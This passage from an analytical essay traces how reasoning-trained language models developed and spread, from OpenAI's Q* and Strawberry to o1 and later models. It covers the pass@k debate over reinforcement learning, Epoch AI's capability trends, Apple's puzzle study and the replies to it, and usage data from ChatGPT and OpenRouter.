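The field never abandoned the idea, though. Groups at Google, DeepMind and OpenAI published work on training models with checked answers or checked steps between 2022 and early 2024. A lack of interest can explain why there were few such groups and why their experiments were modest, but it can't explain the whole delay at OpenAI, where Brown says the leadership kept investing despite early setbacks. OpenAI was the first to turn the idea into a product, which fits the view that the main shortage was persistence. But OpenAI also had one of the strongest base models,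 and one case isn't enough to separate their effects.

### What OpenAI had before September 2024

If OpenAI had the method working long before it released a product, part of the delay between idea and product was a company's choice. The company hasn't published a history of the project, so the dates come from press reports, mostly with unnamed sources, and from what employees have said since:

- **First half of 2022.** Lightman joins OpenAI, by his own account about two and a half years before the interview, and spends most of his time on mathematics.
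- **November 2023, before Altman's dismissal.** Altman tells a conference audience that in the past couple of weeks he was "in the room" as the company pushed back the "veil of ignorance". Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) connects the remark with the reasoning project. In the quoted words, Altman doesn't name one.
- **November 2023, after his return.** Several researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023), which relies on two unnamed people. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, gives the project's name as Q*.
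- **Early 2024.** Two people see demonstrations that OpenAI staff tell them are Q*. This comes from a later Reuters story carried by StratNews Global, again without names.
- **May 2024.** Reuters sees an internal document about a project called Strawberry. It reports this in July, in Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* (2024), and says that Strawberry is Q* under a new name. OpenAI's spokesperson doesn't answer the questions about Strawberry directly.
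- **12 September 2024.** OpenAI releases o1-preview. Metz (2024) reports that the internal name was Strawberry, and Brown confirms this in the interview.

The link from Strawberry to o1 is therefore solid, but the link from Q* to Strawberry is weaker. When the interviewer joked that Strawberry was a more relatable name than Q*, Brown moved on without comment. The podcast Core Memory said in January 2026 that the researcher Jerry Tworek had worked on Q* "before it was Strawberry before it was o1". That supports the link, but it is a journalist's description, not a company record. In 2023 many outsiders guessed from the name that Q* combined Q-learning with A*, a search algorithm. That would make it quite unlike the training that DeepSeek later published. Even if Q* became Strawberry, its method may have changed.

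If the November 2023 discovery was an early form of o1's method, the 22 months divide into three parts. The wait for GPT-4 lasted at most four months, until its release in March 2023, and probably less, because OpenAI must have had the model before then. The search for a method that worked took eight more months, and another ten passed between the internal result and the product. The eight- and ten-month figures depend on the unconfirmed link between the discovery and o1.

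The ten-month gap doesn't clearly show that OpenAI was holding back. After getting a result on one model, a company still has to check that it holds up in a larger run, test for safety and work out how to serve long answers to customers. OpenAI also released o1-preview unfinished. According to Metz, the company said that it still lacked web browsing and file uploads, and Brown recalls an internal debate about whether users would be disappointed that it wasn't better at everything. A company holding back a finished product would probably have fixed these shortcomings first.

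There is hardly any evidence about the other companies. Hendrycks told Second Thoughts that it was "safe to assume" almost everyone had a model at o1's level internally, and the essay repeats a rumour that Google and Anthropic had something as good as o3. Both remarks date from early 2025, after everyone had seen from o1 what to aim for, so they don't show whether anybody else had the method in 2023.

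### Whether training creates the ability or draws it out

When the idea became feasible also depends on what reinforcement learning does to a model. If it gives the model new abilities, a laboratory could have started with a mediocre base model and trained for longer. If it only makes the model use abilities it already has, laboratories had to wait for a base model that could sometimes solve the problems.

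Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue for the second. They measure a model's reach by pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

In a hypothetical example, a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Training raises its success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second.

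| Attempts allowed | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 256 | 100% | 50% |

The trained model is nine times as good with one attempt, but the base model overtakes it at fourteen attempts. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models for maths, code and questions about images. On one maths set, a 32-billion-parameter base model beat its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME, trained models that began almost 30 points ahead eventually fell behind as the number of attempts grew. They concluded that reasoning ability after this training is "bounded by the base model". Distillation did extend reasoning ability beyond that of the base model.

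With enough attempts, a model will sometimes guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the chains for the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound chain for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model had one for 23 of its 25. The pattern was similar for code, where a program is unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

Zeng and colleagues had reported the opposite a month earlier. Their trained Mistral Small stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of its base model at every number of attempts up to 128. Differences between the base models may at least partly explain the disagreement. Mistral Small did almost no checking or backtracking before training, so training could add these habits, while most of the models that Yue and colleagues tested came from the Qwen 2.5 family, which already had them. But Yue and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1,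 which, like Mistral Small, learned to check its work during training, and its base model still caught up.

Work from 2026 has mostly moved towards agreeing with Yue and colleagues about the limit of plain reinforcement learning, while finding ways around it. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, start from a weakness in GRPO. The model learns nothing when every attempt in a group fails, so problems just beyond its ability don't help it improve. In their tests on five models, ordinary training lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average.

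Cai and colleagues' method makes up to 256 attempts at every problem to find the limit of what the model can solve. It then picks twenty problems near that limit, fine-tunes the model on a stronger model's solutions to them, and returns to reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was 9.8 points above the base models. The title presents this as an answer to Yue and colleagues, but the gain came with a teacher's help, and Yue and colleagues had already found that a teacher can help a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. The small amount of teaching needed is more surprising. Cai and colleagues also cite work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning alone expands what a model can solve.

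Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, ran a similar test on factual questions that the model had to answer without any chain of thought. Factual questions make it easier to separate what the model knows from what it can recall, because training on one set of facts can't teach it different ones. Reinforcement learning improved recall by a relative 27% or so. The trained model often did as well with one or two attempts as the original model did with 16 or 32, and the gap had largely closed by 256 attempts.

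One of their results complicates the argument about groups in which every attempt fails. Facts that the untrained model didn't produce once in 128 attempts made up about 18% of the training data, yet training on these alone gave about 83% of the full gain. The model occasionally produced some of them over many rounds of training, and each success made the next more likely. When a model fails every attempt at a problem in a test, the correct answer may only be rare, and a longer run has more chances to find it.

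The same ambiguity affects habits. In *Re²*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for giving up on a bad line of reasoning and starting again. The models did this in 0.5% of cases before training and in over 30% afterwards. The habit was technically there before training, but for someone who gets one answer per question, a model that does something once in two hundred times effectively can't do it.

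If training mainly draws out ability the base model already has, the idea became feasible as soon as a base model could occasionally solve suitable problems. For MATH that was June 2022 at the latest, when the 62-billion-parameter Minerva could solve most of the problems at least once in 256 tries. For AIME it was later, probably with GPT-4 or one of its successors. When R1-Zero's training began, its base model could already solve 15.6% of AIME problems.

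If training can create ability, the date depends on how long a training run somebody was willing to pay for, and a weaker model might have been enough in 2022. The short runs on small models offer little support for this, since Llama 3.1 stayed at 0.2% on AIME. But they don't rule it out, because the largest model that Yue and colleagues tested has 32 billion parameters, a twentieth of R1-Zero's size, and they suggest that larger runs might produce new abilities. If a little teaching extends what a model can do, people would have had to do the teaching in 2022, when there was no stronger reasoning model to copy. Gandhi and colleagues' Llama needed only examples of checking and backtracking, which people can write, and the answers in them didn't have to be right.

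## Choosing an end date: release, copying and reliability

Between September 2024 and August 2025, reasoning models went from an unfinished preview to a standard part of OpenAI's main product. Five dates in that period could mark the end of the lag.

| End point | Date | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 0 |
| OpenAI releases the full o1 | 5 December 2024 | 84 |
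| DeepSeek releases R1, the first open model of similar strength | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| Most large developers have a reasoning model | January or February 2025 | 131 to 165 |
| OpenAI merges reasoning into its general product, GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 329 |

### The preview and the full release

If a first product is something that people outside the developer can use, the end date is 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. The argument for using December, when the full o1 came out, is that the preview was much weaker. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best ordinary model when o1-preview came out, scores 130.0, o1-preview 135.8 and the full o1 142.7. The full o1 therefore improved on the preview by 6.9 points, more than the preview's 5.8-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

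The preview looks weaker still on longer practical work. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In the METR figures that Epoch AI reproduces, Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed 19 minutes and o1-preview 22. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still an ordinary model, reached 30 minutes in October 2024, within six weeks of the preview's release. The full o1 reached 39 minutes.

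Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) also favour December in *State of AI*, a study of traffic on the model marketplace OpenRouter. They call o1 the first widely adopted reasoning model and date it to 5 December. Epoch AI gives 17 December, which matches the version name in the METR data. But wide adoption measures uptake, and an earlier release still counts as a product even if it was weak.

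R1's release is another possible end date for measuring how the method spread, because from then on the method no longer depended on one supplier. According to Interconnects, DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that let companies build on it and train on its output. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1, about 27 times as much.

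With the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, customers no longer had to choose a separate model to get reasoning. Anthropic had come close to this in February 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a single model that can answer with or without extended thinking. August 2025 therefore marks a change in OpenAI's product line more than in the technology.

The best end date for a first product is 12 September 2024, and the main alternative is twelve weeks later.

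### How long copying took

The dates below come mostly from Epoch AI's list of models. The list includes only versions that Epoch scored, so it may omit earlier previews from some developers. Dates marked "by" are the latest possible.

| Developer | First reasoning model | Date | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
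| Moonshot AI | Kimi k1.5 | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| Alibaba | QwQ | By 21 January 2025 | 131 at most |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | By 21 January 2025 | 131 at most |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 165 |
| xAI | Grok 3 mini | By 9 April 2025 | 209 at most |
| Mistral | Magistral Small | 10 June 2025 | 271 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 573 |

Two rows rely on Interconnects, which reported on 21 January that Kimi k1.5 had come out on the same day as R1 and mentioned QwQ as an existing source of reasoning text. Meta's row is a judgement, because Epoch AI, for simplicity, counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model. Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, was an ordinary chatbot, so the table uses the next Meta model on the list.

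The median lag for the eight followers is 148 days, or about five months. Five of the nine developers had a reasoning model by 21 January 2025. The third of the five large American developers (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta) to release one did so on 24 February.

Building a reasoning model is easier than building one as good as OpenAI's. R1 scores 139.7 on Epoch's index, above o1-preview but three points below the full o1, which it roughly matched on the AIME maths contest. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first rival to pass the full o1 on the index, on 31 March 2025, 116 days after o1's release. The Decoder, a news site, reports from Epoch's data that o1 led the index for just over three months, the second-longest lead after GPT-4's of about a year.

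Copying o1 was probably quicker than copying GPT-4 because a company with a good base model needed only to add a new stage of training. Five months also understates the development time of companies that started before OpenAI's announcement, as DeepSeek did.

### A speed-up that seems to start too early

Epoch AI estimates that AI began improving faster in April 2024, about five months before the change should have appeared if reasoning training caused it. Its researchers took the best score on the index at each date up to December 2025 and fitted two straight lines that join at a break. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024, when the rate of improvement rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% interval for the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024, ending just before the release of o1-preview in September.

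The method of fitting could have moved the date, because the two lines had to meet. If a new kind of model makes scores jump, joined lines can only approximate the jump by starting the steep part early. A later analysis by Epoch AI, using data from September 2026, fits separate lines to reasoning and ordinary models. On 12 September 2024 the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the ordinary one at 132.6, a gap of 4.7 points. The lines rise by about 14.2 and 6.4 points a year, so if both ran backwards they would meet after

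4.7 / (14.2 − 6.4) ≈ 0.6 years

or in early February 2024. A jump in September followed by faster progress could therefore look like a bend in the spring, even if nothing changed until September.

One data point probably also moved the break earlier. The first analysis gives Gemini 1.5 Pro a score of 132.3 and a May 2024 release date. The later list has two versions, one from May with a score of 127.2 and one from 24 September with 132.7. The first analysis seems to have paired the May release date with the September version's score, which made progress before o1 look faster than it was.

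DeepSeek's models give a cleaner estimate of what reasoning training contributed, because V3 and R1 have the same base model. V3 scores 133.1 on the index and R1, released 25 days later, scores 139.7. The 6.6-point difference is about a year's progress for ordinary models. Some of it comes from R1 writing longer answers, and so using more inference-time compute, but the training makes those longer answers useful.

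The faster trend after the jump is harder to explain. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures and checked how well each predicted later models. On three measures (the index, METR's task lengths and a combined maths score), the best description was two separate lines, with a one-off jump for reasoning models and then progress two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well. In the same few months, developers also began using more compute for answers and more for reinforcement learning, so the effects can't be separated in these data. Epoch counts every frontier model after GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as a reasoning model, which leaves no later ordinary frontier models for comparison.

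The fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no speed-up. It has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily miss a change. The other three measures rely heavily on maths and programming, where programs can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Reasoning training very likely explains the jump in those fields and part of the faster progress since, but there is much less evidence for fields where answers are hard to check.

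### Apple's puzzles

A product can be on sale before it is reliable. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 study from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues argued that reasoning models break down completely once problems become complex enough. They tested the models on four puzzles whose size they could change, using simulators to check every move. They distrusted maths benchmarks because models may have seen the questions and nobody can make a contest problem slightly harder in a controlled way.

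The best-known puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi. A player moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023. The others were checker-swapping and block-stacking puzzles and River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there.

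Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and compared R1 with V3, using 25 attempts at each puzzle size and a limit of 64,000 tokens. The non-reasoning versions did as well or better on small puzzles with fewer tokens, and the reasoning versions did better on medium ones. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero. Near the size where their accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models also wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left.

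Two other results are harder to explain by lack of room. Models given the solution algorithm in the prompt still failed at about the same puzzle size. Claude also solved the 31-move Hanoi puzzle almost every time but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that River Crossing solutions are rarer on the web, and concede that the number of moves is a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is for a model.

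### The replies to Apple

The most widely shared reply was Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which raised three objections:

- Long Hanoi solutions may not fit in the output limit. At 10 tokens a move, 64,000 tokens hold the moves for about twelve disks.
- River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat for three, yet the study counted those puzzles as failures.
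- When asked for a program that solves the fifteen-disk puzzle instead of a list of moves, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials to give a reliable rate.

The Decoder later reported that Lawsen had meant the paper, most of which Claude wrote, as a joke and that it was full of errors. Its River Crossing objection was still sound. In a revised version of their own paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve disks. The models still failed many of the remaining puzzles, starting at three pairs in River Crossing and seven or eight disks in Hanoi, where the moves take at most about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen's paper concedes that accuracy collapses well before models reach the output limit, and suggests that they choose to stop early.

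A better explanation for Hanoi came in January 2026. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) repeated the test with randomly labelled disks, so that models couldn't recite a memorized solution, and found the same collapse. The results fitted a model in which small random errors accumulate. With a constant chance of getting each move right, the chance of a perfect solution falls very quickly:

| Disks | Moves | No mistakes, if 99% of moves are right | No mistakes, if 99.9% are right |
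|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

At 99% accuracy per move, the first mistake comes after about a hundred moves on average, roughly where the Apple team saw models fail with ten disks. The team had argued that chance wasn't the cause, because R1 still collapsed when it always picked the most probable token. But that rules out only random sampling, since the most probable token can also be wrong. Accumulated mistakes don't explain the failure on an 11-move River Crossing puzzle, however, so the study did find at least one weakness that isn't just a matter of length.

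The weakness may remain. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine puzzles, argues that performance still collapses when a puzzle requires a model to track too many steps.

How much this matters for the end date depends on what counts as the product. Lawrence Chan, a researcher quoted by The Decoder, asks why anyone should judge a model without its tools when even ChatGPT can run code. Shojaee and colleagues answer that letting a model run a known program shows nothing about its reasoning, much as a calculator would spoil a test of integration by hand. They are right about reasoning, but a customer buys the model with its tools. So a model's failure to list 255 moves by hand is a poor reason to call the product immature in 2025, and its failure to follow a few simple rules for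 11 moves is a better one.

### Harder mathematics

The Apple team also compared the models on maths at equal token budgets. On 500 MATH problems, the reasoning models had little advantage when the ordinary versions could make several attempts. The advantage was larger on the 2024 AIME and larger again on the 2025 one. Either reasoning helps more on harder problems, or the ordinary models had seen more of the older questions. People found the 2025 contest easier than the 2024 one, which supports the second explanation.

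Comparing maths scores over several years is difficult because developers exhaust one set of problems and move to another. For its combined maths score, Epoch AI puts the hardest MATH problems, mock AIME contests and FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems, on a common scale. It estimates the chance that model *i* solves problem *j* as

σ(*a*ⱼ(θᵢ − *b*ⱼ))

where θᵢ is the model's ability, *b*ⱼ is the problem's difficulty, *a*ⱼ is how sharply the problem separates strong models from weak ones, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Models that have taken different tests can then share a scale, provided that enough models took both. This is one of the three measures that sped up with reasoning models.

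## Measuring commercial use since 2024

When reasoning models came into wide use depends on whether one counts users or tokens. In August 2025, 7% of ChatGPT's free users used a reasoning model on a given day. By the end of that November, reasoning models handled more than half of the tokens on the model marketplace OpenRouter. Both figures can be true because a small number of heavy users, many of them programmers, can account for most of the tokens.

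### Users of ChatGPT

Within three days of GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025, Altman gave figures for the share of ChatGPT users who used a reasoning model each day. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, quoted them:

| Plan | Before GPT-5 | After GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Free | under 1% | 7% |
| Plus | 7% | 24% |

Willison took this as a sign that few people had used the old menu to switch away from GPT-4o. The $20-a-month Plus subscription included access to reasoning models, but eleven months after o1-preview was released, 93% of Plus subscribers didn't use one on a typical day.

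A daily share is hard to interpret. The figure would be 7% whether the same 7% of subscribers used a reasoning model every day or every subscriber used one once every two weeks. Someone who gets one reasoning answer in a day counts the same as someone who gets fifty. The later figures also come from the first days of a new product, when many people were trying it out, and Altman is the only source for them.

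Altman gave no figure for all users together, but a rough one is possible. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) puts ChatGPT at 35 million consumer subscribers in July 2025 and nearly 800 million weekly users in August, so about 4.4% of users paid. If the same proportion holds on a single day, and all subscribers behave like Plus users, the overall share after GPT-5 was

0.956 × 7% + 0.044 × 24% ≈ 7.7%

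The same calculation for the period before GPT-5 gives at most 1.3%. Subscribers probably use ChatGPT on more days than free users, so the true shares are likely somewhat higher. Even so, most of the people who started using reasoning models that week were on the free plan.

### Automatic routing and its withdrawal

Most of those free users had not asked for reasoning. GPT-5's router examined each question and sent it to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, paying users could also choose the reasoning model themselves from a menu. The 7% for free users therefore mostly measures automatic routing, while the 24% for Plus users combines routing with the users' own choices.

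The router was unpopular from the start, as Goldman (2025) reported within a week in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*. The Decoder describes complaints that the routing was opaque and unreliable, and that GPT-4o had disappeared without warning. Some users suspected OpenAI of steering expensive questions to cheap models. Paying customers had some basis for this, since OpenAI had at first sharply cut their limit on reasoning requests, though it later raised the limit to 3,000 messages a week. But by Altman's figures, the router gave free users reasoning far more often than they had chosen it themselves.

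On 11 December 2025, four months after introducing automatic routing, OpenAI ended it for free users and for subscribers to Go, a cheaper $5-a-month plan. Both groups then got the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they picked the reasoning model from a menu. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router.

Three explanations are in circulation:

- **Choice.** OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* give the reason as "to maximize choice". OpenAI also told the magazine WIRED that feedback showed free and Go users preferred the standard chat, and that it might bring routing back once the technology improved.
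- **Waiting.** The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* relays a claim from one unnamed source that the router reduced the number of daily users, because a reasoning model can take minutes to answer.
- **Cost.** Reasoning models are more expensive to run. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* treats this as the motive, but that is the site's own reading. OpenAI had not answered its questions when the article appeared.

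The explanation about choice is the weakest of these. OpenAI could have left routing on and let people turn it off, and in March 2026 it gave paying users that setting. Waiting and cost are both plausible explanations, but they are hard to separate because longer answers take more time and cost more. In January and February 2026, OpenAI shortened the standard thinking time for people who had selected the reasoning model, and it explained the January cut by saying that users preferred faster responses. Some impatience among people who had chosen the slow model supports the explanation about waiting, although the cuts would also have saved money.

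OpenAI has since made reasoning easier for free users to find without making it automatic again:

| Date | Free and Go users | Plus and Pro users |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Choose Thinking from a menu | Router stays on |
| March 2026 | Choose Thinking from a menu | Automatic switching becomes a setting |
| August 2026 | Press a Think button | Set the amount of thinking with a slider |
| December 2026 | Press a Think button | Choose a thinking level; no automatic setting on the web |

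OpenAI described the August changes in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), where it also promised free users unlimited text chats. By early December, automatic extra thinking was a setting for business customers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

OpenAI's 2026 usage reports do not update Altman's percentages. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), published in June, shows that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up and have tried twice as many kinds of task, but it gives no share for reasoning. Epoch AI wrote in December 2025 that only a small fraction of users regularly used reasoning modes. If free users went back to their old habits and Plus users kept their new ones, the overall share would have fallen from about 8% to about 2%. A Think button is easier to find than the old menu was, so the present figure could well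 be higher.

The distinction between reasoning models and other models, which the percentages depend on, has also become less clear. In November 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5.1 Instant, a fast model that does a little reasoning on harder questions. Since August 2026 the same model has produced both the quick and the slow answers for Plus and Pro subscribers. Counting the users of "a reasoning model" no longer separates people who want a long chain of thought from people who don't. A useful new figure would have to record how long the model reasons.

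### Tokens on OpenRouter

Aubakirova and colleagues analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic. Reasoning models accounted for a negligible share in early 2025 and more than half by late November, when the data end. In the study's last weeks, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 handled the most reasoning traffic, followed by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro had led a few weeks earlier, with R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 also near the top.

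The share includes every token that goes into or comes out of a reasoning model. It is not the share of text that consists of reasoning. By late 2025 an average request on OpenRouter contained more than 6,000 tokens of prompt and about 400 tokens of response, with the chain of thought included in the response. Model-written text therefore made up only about

400 / (6,000 + 400) ≈ 6%

of the traffic, and the chains of thought were at most that. Reasoning models probably write longer responses than the average, but the prompts would still dominate. Most of what the study measures is the code, documents and conversation history that customers sent to these models.

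Counting tokens also gives people with long prompts more weight. Suppose that 90 people each ask an ordinary model one question, at 1,000 tokens for question and answer together. Ten others use a coding assistant built on a reasoning model, and each makes five requests of 20,000 tokens. These invented numbers give three quite different shares for reasoning models:

| Unit | Reasoning models | Total | Share |
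|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Requests | 50 | 140 | 36% |
| Tokens | 1,000,000 | 1,090,000 | 92% |

The real gap between ChatGPT's users and OpenRouter's tokens is also partly due to the companies' different customers. OpenRouter's are largely developers, who pick a model for each request, so their choice is more deliberate than a free ChatGPT user's. But part of the rise in reasoning models' share reflects which models were available. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* (2025) reports that nearly all paid use of Anthropic's models on OpenRouter moves to the newest one within two months. If the newest model can reason, the share of reasoning models rises even if customers switched for some other reason. Some customers switch more slowly. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older and cheaper model, remained the most used of Google's models for a while after several versions of Gemini 2.5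 came out.

A reasoning model's traffic isn't necessarily made up of hard problems, either. Roleplay, casual chat and entertainment often accounted for more than two thirds of the tokens going through DeepSeek's models. That figure combines R1 with DeepSeek's ordinary models, so it doesn't show how much of the roleplay used a chain of thought.

Employees of OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, wrote the study. They call the platform a "representative lens" on the use of language models, but concede in the limitations section that it gives only a partial view. It leaves out companies that buy directly from a developer, models that people run on their own machines, and developers' internal use. Reasoning models' share of more than half the platform's traffic is strong evidence that they had become normal for its customers, but weak evidence about everybody else.

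### The part played by coding agents

Much of the growth in tokens comes from programming. Aubakirova and colleagues report that its share of OpenRouter's traffic rose from about 11% in early 2025 to more than 50% by November. Requests to write or debug code often contain more than 20,000 tokens, because the assistant sends the model large parts of an existing program. Many of these requests come from agents, which work through a task in steps, calling tools and sending the results back to the model each time, so a single instruction can set off many long requests.

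The starting figure of 11% is less reliable than the later one because, according to the study, consistent labels for the subject of a request only became available in May 2025. The labels also come from a sample of about 0.25% of requests, limited to customers who agreed to share data in return for a discount, and the classifier sees only the first 1,000 characters of each prompt. The direction of the change is probably right, since average prompts quadrupled in length and programming accounted for most of that growth.

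Anthropic's models accounted for more than 60% of spending on programming for most of the period, and first fell below that level in the week of 17 November. OpenAI's share grew from about 2% in July to 8%. Programming and technology made up more than 80% of the traffic to Anthropic's Claude models.

OpenAI publishes user counts for its agents. Codex, its coding agent, passed 5 million weekly users at the end of May 2026 and reached about 8 million by mid-July. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) reports that Codex and ChatGPT Work together reached 10 million later that month. ChatGPT Work, launched on 9 July, makes documents and spreadsheets and carries out tasks across a person's apps. It runs on the GPT-5.6 model family, which includes what OpenAI calls its flagship reasoning model, so people who use ChatGPT Work rely on reasoning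 without having to select it.

The Next Web points out that the 10 million are weekly users, not paying customers, and that the figure is the company's own estimate. Altman had also repeatedly reset the usage limits, which encourages people to use the agents more. Ten million is about 1% of the more than 900 million weekly users OpenAI claimed for ChatGPT in the same month.

Few consumers have an obvious need for long chains of thought. In a US poll that Epoch AI ran with Blue Rose Research in late 2025, 58% of people who had used AI in the past week had used it to look things up, and only 18% had used it for technical tasks. A quick answer is often enough for looking something up, so the low share of ChatGPT users who use reasoning models may partly reflect what they ask. It doesn't necessarily mean that the models are hard to find or too slow.

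### Businesses, prices and spending

Data on business use rarely separate reasoning models from other AI. Epoch AI used 2025 data from Ramp, a company that issues corporate cards, to estimate that nearly 40% of American businesses were paying for some AI product. Ramp's customers may be quicker than most to try new technology, so the national figure could be lower. The estimate also covers everything from a single chatbot subscription to a large software project.

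Payment records miss some use of AI at work. In the late 2025 poll, 36% of recent AI users had used AI to help with their work, but only 18% said their job gave them access to a chatbot, and another 18% weren't sure. Some people are probably using free or personal accounts at work, so a count of business subscriptions would leave them out. The poll doesn't show how many respondents used reasoning models.

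ChatGPT subscriptions are a rough test of whether reasoning persuaded more people to pay. The first three rows below come from press reports that Epoch AI collected. The last is OpenAI's own count, reported in Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* in July 2026.

| Date | Paying users | All users | Share paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 6 million | 110 million | 5.5% |
| December 2024 | 16 million | 350 million | 4.6% |
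| April 2025 | 20 million | 500 million | 4.0% |
| July 2026 | more than 50 million | more than 900 million | about 5.6% |

The number of paying users grew more than eightfold, but the share of users who paid was about the same in July 2026 as it had been eight months before o1-preview. Reasoning may still have affected sales. Many of the new users were in poorer countries, where a subscription costs more relative to incomes, and the share might have kept falling without reasoning models.

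Revenue also doesn't isolate demand for reasoning models. OpenAI's annualized revenue, its recent revenue scaled to a full year, rose from about $13 billion in August 2025 to about $19 billion in mid-December. Epoch AI treats revenue as a measure of total use, which reflects both the number of users and how much each one uses. But the total covers every OpenAI product, and nobody outside the company can tell how much customers would have paid if it had offered only ordinary models.

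The prices customers paid on OpenRouter are more informative than the list prices, because customers get a discount when they resend the same text. The table shows the average price paid for prompts and responses combined, and each model's use as a percentage of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The percentages are converted from the logarithms published by Aubakirova and colleagues.

| Model | Price paid per million tokens | Use |
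|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.15 | 65% |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025 version) | $0.39 | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $1.94 | 93% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $1.96 | 100% |
| GPT-5 Pro | $34.97 | 0.04% |

Customers used two reasoning-capable Claude models more than far cheaper ordinary ones. But they used very little of GPT-5 Pro, a reasoning model at about eighteen times the price, though it was also new when the data ended. Across all models on the platform, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use. This comparison between models doesn't show how a price cut would affect use of any one model, because cheaper models are often weaker too.

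Price per token also understates the extra cost of reasoning. R1's answers to the 2024 maths contest problems were about twelve times as long as GPT-4o's, so at the same price per token they would cost about twelve times as much. This gives businesses that pay by the token a reason to save reasoning models for questions that need them.

Consumers instead pay for longer thinking through their subscriptions. By December 2026 a Plus subscriber could choose two levels of thinking above the instant answer. Pro subscribers, who pay at least $100 a month, also got a higher level and separate Pro models for the hardest tasks. In September 2026 OpenAI added a $500 plan with more use and faster answers. These prices suggest that some customers value the extra computation highly, but OpenAI hasn't said how many people are on each plan.

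### How to judge an uptake claim

Anyone who reads that reasoning models are now widespread, or that hardly anyone uses them, can check the claim in four steps:

1. **Find out who is counted.** Establish whether the figure covers consumers, developers, businesses or everyone, and over what period. A weekly count is larger than a daily one for the same product. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), for example, leaves out Codex and the business and education versions of ChatGPT, and so understates use at work.
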